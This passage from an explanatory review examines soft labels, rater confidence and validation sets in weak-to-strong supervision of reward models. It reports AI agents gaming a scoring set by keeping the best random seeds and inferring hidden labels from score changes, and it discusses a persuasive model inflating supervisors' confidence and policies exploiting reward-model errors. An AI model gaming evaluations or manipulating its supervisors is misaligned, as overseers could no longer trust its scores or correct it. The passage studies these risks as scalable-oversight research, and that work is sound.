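| A reward model | About 60% of raters would choose "yes", according to the model | The same things, plus the reward model's own errors |

Reward models are the most common source of soft labels, but they learn from records of which response each rater chose, and these don't show how sure the rater was. Suppose 100 raters compare two responses and each is 55% sure that A is better. If each rater picks the response they favor, all 100 choose A. Their choices then act like hardened labels, and a reward model learns a probability near 1. If their impressions vary enough that only 55 choose A, their choices act like sampled labels, and the model learns 0.55.

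Many datasets also record only one choice per comparison. The crowdsourced labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* were of this kind, so they don't record how much labelers would disagree on any single item. A reward model can still recover some of that disagreement by averaging over similar comparisons.

Asking raters for more information is an obvious remedy. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, analyze how to mix a rater's single answer with this information. They prove that the KL divergence between the mixed label and the true class probabilities splits into two parts. One depends only on how well the extra information describes the classes the rater did not choose, and the other depends only on the mixing weight and is zero when the mixed label gives the chosen class its true probability.

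Asking a rater for a second choice helps when there are many classes, and experiments showed gains even with one constant mixing weight. A yes-or-no item has only one other class, so the label's accuracy depends only on estimating the probability that the rater's answer is right. If the true probability is 0.6, a label of 0.5 has a divergence of only 0.02, while a label of 0.9 has one of 0.31. Overconfidence is the worse mistake here, so it is important to know how confident people are when they are wrong.

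### Is human uncertainty informative on hard questions?

Burns and colleagues' weak models were typically well calibrated, but they had trained on correct labels for the same task. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such training on questions beyond their ability.

On one difficult task, people's confidence barely predicted whether they were right. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) asked experts and junior researchers to judge research and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Experts' confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when wrong. Its correlation with correctness was 0.056 over 384 ratings, which is consistent with no relationship. With 2,530 ratings, the juniors' correlation of 0.095 was statistically significant but still very small. Experts' familiarity with the topic did not predict correctness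 either.

If a developer turned these ratings into soft labels, mapping a rating of 1 to a probability of 0.5 and a rating of 5 to a probability of 1, the average correct expert rating would push an undecided student by 0.32 and the average wrong one by 0.31. Correct labels would count only about 5% more than wrong ones, so soft labels would have almost no advantage over hardened ones.

Overconfidence also tends to grow with difficulty, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists documented this effect in people decades ago, and finds it in language models too. Across its tests, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, and their confidence did not fall enough as questions got harder. A developer who checks raters' calibration on questions with known answers, which are likely to be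 easier, would therefore trust their confidence too much on the rest.

Other evidence is more favorable. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged arguments containing logical fallacies. They were often more easily taken in by hasty generalizations, but were also less confident about them. They were more confident about slippery slopes and appeals to the majority, which they rated as less logical. Their confidence was therefore lower on some of their errors, at least when comparing types of fallacy. Language models showed the opposite pattern, with higher confidence on the fallacies they found more logical. Soft labels from people would give such errors less weight, while soft labels from models would give them more. Experiments that use a model as the supervisor may therefore be poor evidence about human confidence, whether or not their results favor soft labels.

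Disagreement may be a better signal than stated confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared human scorers of student work with three small models. All three models were less confident on the items where human scorers disagreed. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.83, while Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. This suggests that disagreement reflects something about the item, not just noise among the scorers. Disagreement does not help identify items where every scorer makes the same mistake, which is the case that matters most when a task is beyond all of them.

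The model under supervision can also affect its supervisors' confidence. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people evaluating claims generally became more confident after reading AI-written text, whatever its rhetorical style. Good explanations can also make people more accurate, so this isn't necessarily harmful. But a persuasive model could raise its supervisors' confidence without raising their accuracy, and with soft labels, that added confidence would strengthen the training signal the model receives.

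Weighting by confidence could also favor the supervisor's own answers. Workers in Ye and colleagues' study were more confident when they preferred a human response than when they preferred the model's. Where the model's response really was better, a confidence-weighted label would understate its advantage.

Researchers can look for signs of error in a model supervisor's internal state, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do with their trust functions. Developers who rely on human raters have only outward signals, such as disagreement, response time and past accuracy.

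### Can developers choose a method without correct answers?

Burns and colleagues used correct labels to develop their methods, but not for their largest model. The confidence loss still worked very well on that model, which suggests that developers can tune a method where they have correct labels and then apply it where they don't.

EleutherAI draws a less hopeful conclusion from its replication. Because its results varied so much between datasets, the team argues that supervising superhuman models would require the equivalent of a validation set, with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Even if a model generalizes as intended, someone has to verify that it did. The confidence loss shifted PGR by 15 points in both directions, which supports this argument because no one can tell from the weak labels which direction a new task will take. Theory also supports it, because no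 one can determine the best weight to give the student's predictions from unlabeled data alone.

The number of trusted answers needed may be small. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's representation. A simple calculation suggests that comparing label types also takes few answers. Suppose a student trained on soft labels and one trained on hardened labels disagree on 10% of yes-or-no items, and one is 3 points more accurate. Only the disagreements show which student is better, and the better student is right on 65% of them. Checking about 45 disagreements, from about 450 items, would put the difference roughly two standard errors from zero.

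Trusted answers are hard to obtain for questions that people cannot reliably judge. Slow expert review could provide some, as could tasks whose results a computer can check. Easier questions are the most convenient source, but a method that works on them may not work on hard ones. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of all levels. The models improved on average, including on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse, which a validation set of easy puzzles would not have shown.

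A validation set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. The AI agents that raised PGR to 0.97 in the experiments by Wen, Qiu and colleagues could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Some changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. The gains were not just an artifact of these tactics, since the best methods still worked on held-out preference data, and one of the two that the team tested on new tasks transferred to both math and coding. But the agents found those methods with constant access to correct answers.

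One of the agents' methods could replace a single mixing weight. Without using correct labels, it estimates how the weak supervisor's error rate varies with the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's preference, then computes a soft label for each item by Bayes' rule. The strong model's answer therefore counts for more where the supervisor seems unreliable. The method reached a PGR of 0.78, but it has to assume that the strong model's preferences are informative, and that assumption failed in production.

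*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and the trust functions still need correct answers, but for a different task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also train a chain of students, each supervising the next, and find that this beats direct supervision as the students get larger. Such a chain might begin with questions people can check, but someone would still have to verify that the later students had not drifted.

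Accuracy on a fixed set of questions is also an incomplete test of a reward model. Reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs unlike any in the validation set. Burns and colleagues did not study this step. Ye and colleagues found that a related method, direct preference optimization, gained little or nothing when small models supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons. The trained model had to stay close to the starting model to avoid exploiting errors in the comparisons, which kept it from correcting mistakes the starting model had already learned.

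Using the same comparisons to decide which of the original demonstrations to replace with the student's answers, and then retraining from scratch, gave better results. When more of the student's answers won their comparisons than the method allowed in one round, it kept those in which the supervisor was most confident. Replacing demonstrations without this check made performance worse. Even an unreliable supervisor was therefore useful for deciding when to trust the student.
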